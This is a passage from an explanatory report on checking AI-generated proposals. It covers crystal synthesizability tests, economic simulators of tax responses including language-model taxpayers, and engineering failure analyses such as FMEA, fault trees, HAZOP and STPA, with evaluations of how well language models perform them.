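| PU-CGNF | 77% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynthNN | 14% |
| Both thermodynamic limits | 16% |

Three of the four models seem to accept far too many oxides. They accepted between 39% and 66% of the 679 oxides more than 200 meV above the hull, where successful synthesis would be exceptional. SynthNN's total is close to the yardstick, but only about 170 of the 377 oxides it accepted meet both limits. SynthNN was also less precise than the simple hull rule in the test by Prein and colleagues.

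Schlesinger and colleagues use a calculation as their benchmark rather than a record of failed experiments. Like the original check, the calculation leaves out the entropy of mixing, so their comparison can reveal models that don't account for energy but not models that don't account for disorder. They also computed the energies with a surrogate, which earlier work found to make generated crystals look slightly too stable. That bias would make the 16% share too high.

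A third approach compares proposals with the history of the field. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped 167,500 ICSD entries into families of similar structures. New formulas reported by chemists fell into an existing family 83% of the time. The team then fixed the families as they stood in 2010. Of the crystals that chemists reported later, 61% fell into one of those families, compared with a little under half of MatterGen's public proposals, 36% of GNoME's and 36% of the Materials Project's theoretical entries. Computed crystals in general are thus further from known chemistry, whether or not AI generated them. The GNoME figure comes from a public sample of 5,000 structures, and nobody has fully explained how they were selected.

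Nguyen and colleagues propose using closeness to known families to decide what to try first. The corrected A-Lab results fit this idea, since the targets that A-Lab made were closer on average than the inconclusive ones, but the results don't give the probability of success for a given closeness. A proposed crystal close to known ones is easier to make, but it is also more likely to be one of them already, as happened to A-Lab and to Prein and colleagues. A laboratory that ranks targets this way therefore needs a better novelty check that includes disordered compounds and series of mixtures.

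### What the calculation establishes

According to the calculation, an ordered crystal on the hull could not lower its energy at absolute zero by turning into any other ordered material in the database, within an error of a few tens of meV per atom. This test is useful for discarding candidates hundreds of meV above the hull. It does not show that the ordered arrangement will form at 1,000 kelvin, that a recipe exists, or that the material is new.

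The failures in this field came from different omissions, and better DFT would have prevented only some of them.

| Omission | Resulting error | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation has no term for random mixing | An ordered crystal passes, and a disordered one forms | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| The reference database leaves out disordered compounds | A known material counts as new | Many A-Lab targets |
| The novelty check does not recognise series of mixtures | A neighbour of a known compound counts as new | TaCr₂O₆ |
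| X-rays cannot tell tin from antimony | A good fit counts as proof of order | Lead-antimony oxides |
| The calculation contains no recipe | A stable target does not form | Seven of Prein and colleagues' 16 samples |

For the fifth row, the cause is partly a guess, since a failed synthesis does not show whether the recipe was wrong or the crystal cannot exist. The problems in the first four rows can reinforce one another. For the tin compound, the calculation assumed an ordered crystal, the database contained no disordered rival, and the instrument could not distinguish the two, so all three checks agreed without testing the assumption. The remedy is to work out before the synthesis which measurement would distinguish the predicted crystal from its disordered version. For Mg₃NiO₄, this was the peak at 21.1 degrees. X-ray diffraction offers no usable peak for the tin compound, so the claim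 that it is ordered remains untested until someone uses another technique.

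## Economic proposals: simulating people who react

An economic simulator has to include people's reactions to a proposal, whereas a crystal's energy doesn't change because someone has forecast it. Once a government announces a new tax rate, taxpayers can earn less, move income to another year or leave the country. Their response is usually the least certain part of the calculation.

Suppose an AI system proposes raising the top rate of income tax from 40% to 60%. The income taxed at this rate, called the tax base, totals 100 billion euros a year. The plan would spend the proceeds on 200,000 new childcare workers at 60,000 euros each, or 12 billion a year. According to the proposal, the government will not need to borrow more.

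### What accounting can refute

Some economic plans fail on their own figures. A government has to cover its spending and its old debt with taxes or new debt. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, build this constraint into their simulator:

(1 + r)B₀ + G = B₁ + T,

where B₀ is the debt at the start of the year, r the interest rate on it, G spending, T tax revenue and B₁ the debt at the end. If the plan's tables show G rising by 12 billion, T by 10 billion and B₁ unchanged, the tables are wrong, because debt has to rise by 2 billion. (Asset sales or newly created money would need terms of their own.)

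Another identity holds because every loan has a lender and a borrower:

private surplus = government deficit + current-account balance.

The private surplus is what households and firms take in beyond what they spend and invest, and the current-account balance is what the country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad. The private surplus always equals the government deficit plus the current-account balance. Suppose the deficit is 5% of national income and the current account is at −2%, so the private surplus is 3%. A plan that cuts the deficit to 2%, leaves the current account alone and raises the private surplus to 4% is impossible, because the private surplus would have to be 2 − 2 = 0%. The identity does not show which of the three figures will differ from the plan.

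The supply of workers also limits a plan, as it did for the builders of capture plants. If colleges train 30,000 childcare workers a year and 50,000 qualified people have left the profession, the country can find at most 110,000 workers in two years. A plan that needs 200,000 in that time therefore fails unless it recruits abroad or lowers the required qualification. Five years would be just enough if everyone took a job and nobody left.

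A simulator can enforce such constraints automatically. In *S²-MAS* (2026), a simulation framework with 500 million artificial personas, a ledger allows only feasible household choices. This stops simulated households from spending money they do not have, but it is not evidence of what real households would do with their money. To study that, economists use several kinds of simulator, which differ in how much freedom they give the simulated people.

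| Simulator | What people can do in it | What determines their response |
|---|---|---|
| Static microsimulation | Nothing new | They do not respond |
| Microsimulation with behaviour | Work or earn more or less | A number that the user enters |
| Macroeconomic equilibrium model | Also save, hire and invest with an eye to the future | Assumed preferences and technology |
| Agent-based model | Trade and interact one by one | Rules that a programmer writes or the agents learn |
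| Population of language-model agents | Whatever the prompt allows | The model's training, the prompt and any formula behind it |

### People who do not react

A static microsimulation applies the tax and benefit rules to each household in a large sample, under both the old law and the new one, and scales the results up to the whole population. Modelers have to estimate some of the data in the sample. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, starts from a public file of US tax records that gives only broad age ranges for some taxpayers and no ages for the rest. It uses detailed official tables to assign an age to everyone, and adds children where the file caps the number listed.

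*policyengine* (Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes free software of this kind for the US and the UK from the nonprofit PolicyEngine. A user changes a rule and sees the effect on the budget, poverty, inequality and individual households. For the plan above, a static run multiplies the base of 100 billion by the extra 20 percentage points and returns a gain of 20 billion. The childcare workers cost 12 billion, so the plan passes easily.

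Language models alone are a poor replacement for such software. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models got fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns right. The models misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. AI agents with tools also struggle to file taxes, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. It gave nine models official guidance and an empty workbook, but they had to request some facts from a simulated taxpayer.

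The development notes for PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench v2* (Max Ghenis, 2026) report results for 14 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 invented US households. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the reference value for 72.3% of the amounts, Claude Opus 4.6 for 70.8%, GPT-5.2 for 62.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 61.9%. In an early pilot with five households, GPT-5.2 missed food assistance entirely.

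Three of these models scored 100% when they could use PolicyEngine's calculator, but that figure is almost circular. PolicyEngine also produced the reference answers, which it warns are its own calculations, not official records. The test counted the calculator's output as the model's answer, and if a model omitted the household's details, the test program filled them in. The results without tools are still a good reason to have dedicated software apply the rules. A language model can set up the run, and the checker can then compare the inputs with the written proposal.

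### The number that decides the tax plan

The next step is to let people change how much taxable income they have. Economists summarise this response in the *elasticity of taxable income*, e, which is roughly the percentage by which the base grows when the share of each extra euro that people keep grows by 1%. At a tax rate t they keep 1 − t, so the base varies as (1 − t)^e. The plan cuts the share they keep from 60 to 40 cents, and revenue becomes

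0.6 × 100 × (0.4/0.6)^e billion.

| e | Base after the rise | Revenue | Gain over the present 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 100 billion | 60 billion | 20 billion |
| 0.25 | 90.4 billion | 54.2 billion | 14.2 billion |
| 0.4 | 85.0 billion | 51.0 billion | 11.0 billion |
| 0.6 | 78.4 billion | 47.0 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 1 | 66.7 billion | 40.0 billion | 0 |

The plan gets the 12 billion it needs only if e is below about 0.35. Two well-known estimates from real tax data are 0.25 and 0.40, and only the first would let the plan meet its target. The tax code doesn't specify e, so even a perfect model of the code can't show whether the plan would get enough money.

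The same formula gives the tax rate that raises the most revenue, 1/(1 + e), which is 80% for e = 0.25 and 50% for e = 1. In the last row of the table, revenue is the same at 40% and 60% because the two rates are equally far from the 50% peak.

In a microsimulation with behaviour, the elasticity is an input, so the "behavioural responses" in a report may be just a number somebody chose. The checker should ask where that number came from and run the calculation across the full credible range. The formula also assumes that e stays constant throughout the rise from 40% to 60%. If the studies used to estimate e covered rises of a few points, the plan is outside their domain of validity.

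### The Lucas critique

The policy itself may also change the elasticity. Suppose a country once raised the rate from 40% to 60% for a single year, and its base fell by about 22%, which gives e = 0.6. But many business owners had waited a year before paying themselves. A permanent rise gives them no reason to wait, so the true value for the new plan might be 0.25, and an economist who used 0.6 would predict half the actual gain. The estimate can also be too low, because a permanent rise gives people more time and more reason to move abroad.

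The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in general form in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so an equation fitted to their behaviour under one policy may fail under another. His critique undermined models that had summarised past data well. In those data, for example, high inflation often went with low unemployment. But if a government tried to keep unemployment low through permanent inflation, workers would come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages. In terms of model discrepancy, the simulator's error depends on the policy it is supposed to test.

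Economists responded mainly by modeling the reasons for people's decisions. In a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, households choose how much to work and save, and firms choose how much to hire and invest, taking into account what they expect to happen in the future. The program looks for prices, wages and interest rates that are consistent with all these choices, and simulates the economy under random shocks. If the government changes a tax, the households make new decisions based on the same preferences.

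This brings in effects that the elasticity formula leaves out. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, for instance, abolishing US income tax on Social Security benefits weakens the incentives to save and work and increases federal debt, so wages and national income fall over time. The net cost of the childcare plan depends on what the new workers would otherwise be doing. If all of them would otherwise be unemployed and they pay back a quarter of their cost in taxes, the plan recovers 3 billion. It then needs only 9 billion from the tax rise and passes for any e up to 0.5. If they leave other jobs, most of that recovery disappears.

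A DSGE model still needs numbers for its households' preferences, such as how much extra pay persuades them to give up an hour of free time. Economists estimate these numbers from past behaviour too. Lucas's argument is a reason to prefer them only if they stay the same when policy changes, which is itself an assumption.

### Does the AI Economist escape the critique?

Agent-based models simulate individual people or firms, and the overall result emerges from their interactions. They need not assume that markets clear. But in the classic version, programmers write the rules of behaviour in advance, so the agents may not find new strategies when a tax changes.

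In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed rules with agents that learn. The agents gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. A simulated government sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Through trial and error, the agents learn to increase their utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour, while the government learns which rates give the best social outcome. Zheng and colleagues write that the method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to each new tax.

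The agents responded in ways nobody programmed. High earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low brackets. The agents also affected each other. When the rate on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although that rate did not apply to them. Fitting an elasticity to the taxes and incomes in this world would give about 0.87, but Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes worked best there with a value of about 3. The formula leaves out trade between the agents, so using the measured elasticity gave a worse policy.

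The claim is therefore right in a narrow sense, since the simulation has no fixed equation for behaviour that a tax change could invalidate. But Lucas's argument was about real people, and the agents can adapt only in ways their programmers allowed. They have 50 possible actions, which do not include hiding income or emigrating. Their response also depends on a formula for how much they value coins and dislike labour. Zheng and colleagues roughly adjusted skills and labour costs so that incomes resembled the US distribution of 2018. Populations that respond to taxes very differently could produce that same distribution, so the resemblance does not show that the agents respond as Americans do.

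The often-quoted 16% improvement comes from a 2020 preprint by the same group, which used an earlier version of this game. It is the AI-designed tax's gain over the Saez tax in equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 if all agents own the same number of coins and 0 if one agent owns them all, and productivity is the total number of coins. When human participants played a simplified version, the AI-designed tax did about as well as the Saez tax on that measure. The 2022 paper reports gains of more than 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

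Zheng and colleagues also tested the method in a simpler economy where the Saez formula is known to be optimal, and where it found nearly the same tax rates as the formula. This helps verify the learning method, but it does not validate the simulation against a real economy. They say their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

### Language models as taxpayers

A language model can play a taxpayer from a written description, so researchers do not have to program every rule of behaviour. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated workers choose how many hours to work, and another language-model agent sets the taxes. The workers' skills follow US census data, and each worker has a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success.

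How strongly the simulated workers respond to taxes depends largely on what the researchers wrote into the simulation. A formula calculates each worker's utility from income and hours, and the prompt may include a statement that a cut in hours lowered the worker's utility and that it should now work more. The entrepreneur's description includes a dislike of taxes. Such a simulation can show what follows from these assumptions, but the paper's main experiments compare tax schedules with each other and don't test whether the workers respond as real taxpayers do.

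The results also support a weaker claim than the abstract, which announces better social welfare than Saez's method. In the main comparison with seven tax brackets, the language model's schedule raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% over current US rates, while an adjusted Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in the simpler comparison with three brackets. Karten and colleagues list several limits:

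- Skills never change, and workers adjust their hours within the same tax year.
- All agents run on one small model with 8 billion parameters.
- The descriptions match the census for each characteristic separately but only roughly in combination.
- The simulation has only 100 agents, covers only US tax brackets and leaves out trade.

DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) directly compare language models with measured tax responses in a draft paper, *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?* They described taxpayers with different incomes and jobs, changed the tax rate by five percentage points and asked each model what the person's taxable income would be next year. GPT-4o's answers imply an average elasticity of 0.364, within the range of 0.25 to 0.40 that they take from earlier studies. Those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini imply 1.28. In the childcare plan, an elasticity of 0.364 gives a gain of 11.8 billion,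 just short of the target, while 1.28 gives a loss of 4.3 billion.

GPT-4o's close match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the answer scale is coarse. Suppose a software engineer's tax rate rises from 22% to 27%, so the share she keeps falls by 6.4%. If her elasticity is 0.25, her taxable income falls by 1.6%. The survey counts any change "within 2%" as no change, so her measured elasticity is zero. If her income falls by anything from 2% to 10%, the survey counts it as 6%, and her measured elasticity is 0.94. A thousand people like her, each with a true elasticity of 0.25, would have an average measured elasticity of zero. In GPT-4o's average of 0.364, 80.5% of the answers count as zero and the rest are large.

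The model's training data probably also included the literature on tax elasticities, so agreement with published estimates does not independently confirm them. DeBacker and Ghenis accept that the survey measures models' assumptions about taxpayers. They also claim that the models correctly show richer people responding more, but their own regression for GPT-4o shows richer people responding slightly less.

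GPT-4o-mini also played the participants in a repeat of a laboratory experiment in which people choose how much to work. Under one tax, the rate jumps from 25% to 50% for anyone who works more than 20 units. Between 78% and 88% of the human participants stayed below 20, compared with 89–97% of the simulated ones. Under flat taxes, the two groups were almost the same. The model responded to the tax in the right direction and by nearly the right amount, but its choices varied much less than people's. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

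### Comparing simulated households with real ones

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) observe in *GPS-Bench* that policy simulations are hard to validate without comparing their plausible behaviour with what happened. Their benchmark uses lobbying disclosures, company filings and other public records to link past policies to the people and organisations that reacted.

Mi and colleagues made such a comparison for US households. They used survey data from 2014 to 2018 to train one neural network to predict spending and another to predict working hours, then tested both on data from 2020 to 2024. The predicted and actual distributions overlapped by 94.9% for spending and 78.0% for working hours.

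These figures are less impressive for a policy check than they sound, because a policy check depends on how households change. The networks received each household's earlier spending or hours and had to predict only the change. Most households change little, so the distribution would look roughly right even if the changes were predicted poorly. On a scale where always predicting the average change scores 1 and a perfect prediction scores 0, the error was 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours. The networks therefore explained only about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% of the variation in hours changes.

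Some errors were systematic. In the data, 24.1% of people worked no hours at all, but the network predicted this for only 7.0%. When household income fell, it predicted that spending would typically drop by about 8%, compared with 3% in reality. A government that used the network to plan emergency payments in a recession could overestimate how far spending would fall without the payments.

Mi and colleagues then combined the simulated households with a structural model of firms, banks and government. Starting from 2014, the combined model tracked the level of national output from 2020 to 2024 more closely than an established economic model did. It was no better at predicting yearly growth, and neither model predicted the contraction of 2020. That failure is little evidence of how well the combined model would predict the effects of tax policy, because neither model was given the pandemic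 as an input. When the researchers gave the combined model the fall in working hours, it reproduced the drop in output and spending.

A language model also tried out tax policies in the simulated economy before choosing one. With the pandemic shock, output was 10.29% higher than when a language model chose a policy without trying any out. But that output was also simulated, so the gain may partly come from the simulator's errors, as in any repair loop. There is no record of how the real economy would have performed under those taxes.

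Mi and colleagues' simulated households learned from real data, but they copy behaviour from 2014 to 2018, which is the problem Lucas warned about. The agents in *The AI Economist* adapt to new taxes, but nobody has shown that they adapt as people do. For a feasibility check, the most useful evidence would be that a simulator accurately predicts how real people reacted to a policy it has not seen. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests language models this way, comparing their predictions with how households responded to tax rebates, stimulus payments, changes in unemployment insurance and job loss.

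### What past reforms and pilots add

A past reform can supply the elasticity that the tax code lacks, if the checker can work out what would have happened without it. Suppose one region raised its top rate from 40% to 45%, and its base then shrank by 1%. In a similar region without the reform, the base grew by 2%. The reform therefore seems to have reduced the base by about 3%. The share that people keep fell from 60 to 55 cents, so

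e = ln(0.99/1.02) / ln(0.55/0.60) ≈ 0.34.

With this value, the childcare plan gains 12.2 billion and just passes. But if the first region's base would have grown by 3% without the reform, e is about 0.46, the gain is 9.9 billion and the plan fails. A difference of one percentage point in the assumed growth is enough to change the result. Several reforms in different places and years are therefore better evidence than one, especially if some were about as large as the proposed rise.

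A pilot measures the response to the actual proposal. In a trial of about seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth. For a city considering a similar charge, this result is stronger evidence than a simulation with any number of drivers, although the effect might be smaller in a city with worse public transport.

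A short pilot can understate some responses and exaggerate others, because people who know it will end may postpone a purchase or a house move. A small pilot also hardly changes prices or wages. One town can fill its new childcare posts by hiring from nearby towns, which a whole country cannot do, so a successful local pilot would not test the plan's most doubtful claim about labour.

The government could instead raise the rate in steps, starting with 45%, and decide beforehand what result would stop the next step. At the critical elasticity of 0.35, this first rise would reduce the base by about 3% compared with no rise. If the base fell by clearly more than that, the full plan would probably miss its 12 billion. The government would have to allow for people who delay income while they wait to see whether the next step comes, and it should not hire all 200,000 childcare workers before it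 has the result.

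## Analysing how a proposal could fail

A simulation usually computes what happens when every part works and everyone follows the plan. Suppose an AI system has now designed the water tank with the 100-kilowatt heater in more detail. A controller adjusts the heater according to a temperature sensor, and if the water gets too hot, either of two pumps can send cold water through a coil in the tank. In the simulator, the water reaches 80 °C after 42 minutes and stays within a degree of it. This doesn't show what happens if the sensor sticks, because the simulated sensor always works.

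A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part, step or assumption can fail. Simulating the normal case more accurately doesn't reveal failure modes, so the checker has to search for them separately. Engineers have several established methods for this, each with a different starting point.

| Method | Starting point | Good for finding | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part or step | Single failures and their effects | Combinations of failures |
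| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations of failures that cause it | Events that nobody chose to analyse |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Each flow, temperature or level | Abnormal conditions, whatever their cause | Problems that involve several sections of a plant |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Each command from a controller or person | Accidents in which no part has broken | How likely each accident is |

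### FMEA and its scores

In an FMEA, a team maps the design or process, lists how each part could fail, and notes the causes and effects. It then scores the failures and decides what to change. The work takes time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed 8 analyses. Seven others were not completed because the participants had no time.

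The team traditionally scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (10 means people will almost certainly not notice it in time). The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sticks, water boils and scalds someone | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Worn seal drips on the floor | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

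The drip ranks above the scald because multiplying the scores lets a frequent nuisance outweigh a rare injury. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. The same thing happens in real analyses. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) scored possible failures of radiotherapy planning software, and biased output for some ethnic groups (5 × 7 × 3 = 105) ranked above wrong user permissions (9 × 5 × 2 = 90).

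In 2019 two car industry bodies, AIAG in the US and VDA in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that "action priority" tables would replace the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. The tables assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. When the priority is high, the team must improve prevention or detection, or document why the existing measures are adequate. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced the method.

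The new tables rate both tank failures as low, so they do not put the scald first either. The scald gets this rating because it is scored as rare and fairly easy to prevent in time. If the sensor stuck often enough for an occurrence score of 4, the scald would become a high priority and the drip would stay low. The scald's low rating therefore depends on evidence that the sensor rarely sticks. Under the older approach, according to Quality Digest (2020), any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the product of its scores. Keeping that rule alongside the new tables is sensible.

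### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "the tank overheats and the coil gets no cold water", and works backwards to its causes. If several failures must happen together to cause the event, the team joins them with AND and multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one failure is enough, the team joins them with OR and, for rare failures, adds their probabilities.

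Suppose each cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands. The coil gets no water only if both fail, so if the failures are independent, this happens once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands.

But the pumps may share a power supply, a clogged water intake or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that stops both pumps. The probability of losing both is then

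0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 demands. This is a *common-cause failure*, and it makes the loss of cooling about a hundred times more likely than the first calculation suggested.

| Number of pumps | All failures independent | A tenth of failures stop every pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

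Adding a third identical pump hardly helps. Separate power supplies and different pump designs might reduce the fraction of failures that the pumps share from 10% to 1%, and the two pumps would then fail together about once in 90,000 demands. This fraction is often an educated guess, because shared failures are rare and few owners have enough data to measure it.

A shared part can increase the risk even more. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading in one heating run out of 1,000, and the pumps start only when the same sensor reports a high temperature. The stuck sensor then keeps the heater on and the pumps off, so the tank boils over once in 1,000 runs, however reliable the pumps are. Multiplying the sensor's failure rate by the 1 in 10,000 for the pumps would wrongly give once in 10 million runs. A fault tree reveals this only if the team enters the sensor under both branches and recognises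 it as the same part. A separate thermostat for the pumps would remove the problem.

### HAZOP: changing the conditions

A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and combines the quantities in each section with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For every combination that makes sense, it records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. For the tank, this could produce the following entries:

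- **No flow in the coil.** Someone left a valve closed after maintenance, so both pumps run without cooling anything.
- **Less water in the tank.** With half the water, the same heater warms it twice as fast.
- **Reverse flow in the filling pipe.** When pressure in the mains drops, hot water runs back into the drinking-water supply.
- **Something other than water.** Cleaning fluid remains in the tank and gives off fumes when heated.

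The closed valve shows how HAZOP complements a parts list. An FMEA of the pumps might stop at "pump fails to start" and miss the valve, because the pumps start normally. But HAZOP depends on accurate drawings and on the team's choice of quantities. If nobody lists the water's chlorine concentration, the team probably won't notice that chlorine corrodes the coil.

### STPA: accidents without a broken part

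Suppose a technician drains the tank for cleaning and leaves the controller on automatic. The sensor, now hanging in air, correctly reads 20 °C, and the controller responds to the low temperature by turning the heater to full power. With no water around it, the heater overheats and starts a fire. Every part worked as designed, so a list of ways the parts could break would not include this accident.

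Nancy Leveson developed STPA for such cases. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. For every command, look for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is given in the wrong situation, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
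4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action or otherwise cause the hazard.

Turning on the tank's heater is unsafe when no water covers it, so the heater must stay off unless a level switch detects enough water.

The number of entries grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. STPA doesn't rank these by probability, and it can't cover a person or device missing from the drawing. If the drawing shows the controller but not the technician, the team may never consider the drained tank.

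### Putting each failure into the simulator

The checker can also use the failure modes to choose further simulations. In *fault injection*, the checker introduces one fault at a time, reruns the simulation and compares the result with the acceptance criteria. The results below exclude heat losses.

| Injected fault | Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heater gives half its power | Use 50 kilowatts instead of 100 | 84 minutes to reach 80 °C, so the claim of one hour fails |
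| Sensor reads 5 degrees low | Subtract 5 from every reading | Water settles at 85 °C |
| Sensor sticks at 70 °C during heating | Keep the reading at 70 | Water reaches 100 °C after another 21 minutes |
| Stirrer stops | Impossible, because the equation assumes full mixing | Not represented |
| Water falls below the heater | Impossible, because the equation has no water level | Not represented |

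A design must not pass a fault test if the simulation doesn't represent the fault. If a program switches the stirrer off but the equation never uses that setting, the curve is identical to the normal one and the fault looks harmless. The checker should confirm that each injected fault changes the calculation. Some faults are only partly represented. With the sensor stuck, the simulated water keeps warming past 100 °C because the equation has no term for boiling. The run shows that the design fails, but it can't be used to estimate how much steam the design produces.

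If the simulator omits an effect, the checker can use a different simulator or a physical test, or ask the designer to prevent the fault. For example, a level switch makes it much less likely that the heater will run without water, although the simulator's equation still omits that case. The switch also needs its own entry in the analysis, because it can fail too.

The timing of a fault also matters. If the sensor sticks at exactly 80 °C after the tank has settled, the controller detects no error, and the temperature may drift only slowly. Combinations of faults are harder to cover, because testing 20 faults one at a time takes 20 runs, but those faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A fault tree helps the checker choose the combinations that could cause the worst events.

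### Failure analyses written by language models

Language models can write such lists in minutes. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, but had too few industrial studies to compare them with. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19–37% of model-written scenarios were valid, and that the proposed safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow. If the same range applied to 200 rows, experts would have to find and discard 126 to 162 of them.

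Nair and colleagues had medical physicists, engineers and software developers use four language models to look for failures that earlier analyses of the radiotherapy software had missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. *RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) presents Autodesk's benchmark on product-recall risks, built from 6,874 US recalls between 2000 and 2024.

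| Analysis | Found | Invented, irrelevant or of no use | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, radiotherapy FMEA | 79 new failures among 190 proposals | 44 meaningless or irrelevant, plus 67 duplicates | Not measured |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, unsafe control actions | 39 of 50 correct and useful | 5 incorrect, 6 correct but useless | Not measured |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, loss scenarios | 49 of 50 rated correct and useful | 1 correct but useless | Not measured |
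| Bolanos and colleagues, recall hazards | 73% of recorded hazards | Not measured | 27% |

The 79 new failures are good evidence that models can extend an expert list. Three of them scored above the study's threshold for high risk, and all three involved people assuming that someone or something else had done a check. An earlier expert analysis of the same software had listed 290 failures. But the team removed every failure that experts had already found, so the study can't show how many of those the models would have missed.

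The count of 49 useful loss scenarios is much less convincing. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite that could not send scientific data, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined scenarios unrelated to the system as incorrect, yet their annotators accepted all 22. Excluding them would leave 27 useful scenarios. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training.

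In the recall benchmark, GPT-4o first described a photograph of each product. A language model then used the description to choose every hazard that applied from a list of ten. Its answer counted as correct if it included the recorded reason for the recall. Choosing all ten every time would score 100%, so the 73% score does not measure false alarms. The model found over 90% of choking and crash hazards but only 32% of poisoning hazards, probably because a photograph of a toy doesn't show lead in its paint. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025), Autodesk's own account, also reports close agreement with past risks alongside such limitations. The benchmark tests broad categories of harm, so even a correct answer does not identify the part that fails.

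Models are less reliable at judging how serious a failure is. In the radiotherapy study, the models' average risk priority number was 110, compared with the experts' 36, largely because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. If almost everything scores high, the scores no longer help a team decide what to fix first, even if they look usefully cautious.

They can also underestimate danger. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on safety analyses of cars that accelerate without being told to. Under the industry's standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety class. The best model scored 0.261 on the classes, where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. Across all nine models, 14.9% of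 the cases that experts had placed in classes A to C were wrongly classed as needing no special safety measures. This rose to 41.0% when the models had to write out their reasoning first.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard descriptions, but the study's scores only partly support this. The models almost always correctly identified who was at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to harm was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

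AI models can also invent references. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports a test of a radiotherapy safety chatbot in which all seven answers contained invented material, most often references to guideline sections. The suggested precautions were still plausible. A checker can therefore investigate such suggestions, but should look up every standard the model cites.

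In most of these studies, experts judge the failures a model listed, which is a good way to count bad entries but can't reveal missing ones. To measure omissions, the checker can give the model an older design whose failures are on record and compare the model's list with that record. Ideally the record is not public, so the model can't have learned it.

### When one model writes the design and its failure analysis

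A model that forgets about draining the tank when it designs the controller may also forget about it when it analyses the design. The arithmetic is the same as for the pumps. Suppose the design overlooks a particular hazard with a probability of 10%, and so does the failure analysis. If the oversights are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If half of the oversights have a shared cause, the figure is

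0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)² ≈ 5%.

The 50% is an assumption, but the studies of self-checking in the first section give reason to expect some shared errors. Using a model from another family should reduce them, though models trained on similar texts can still have the same gaps.

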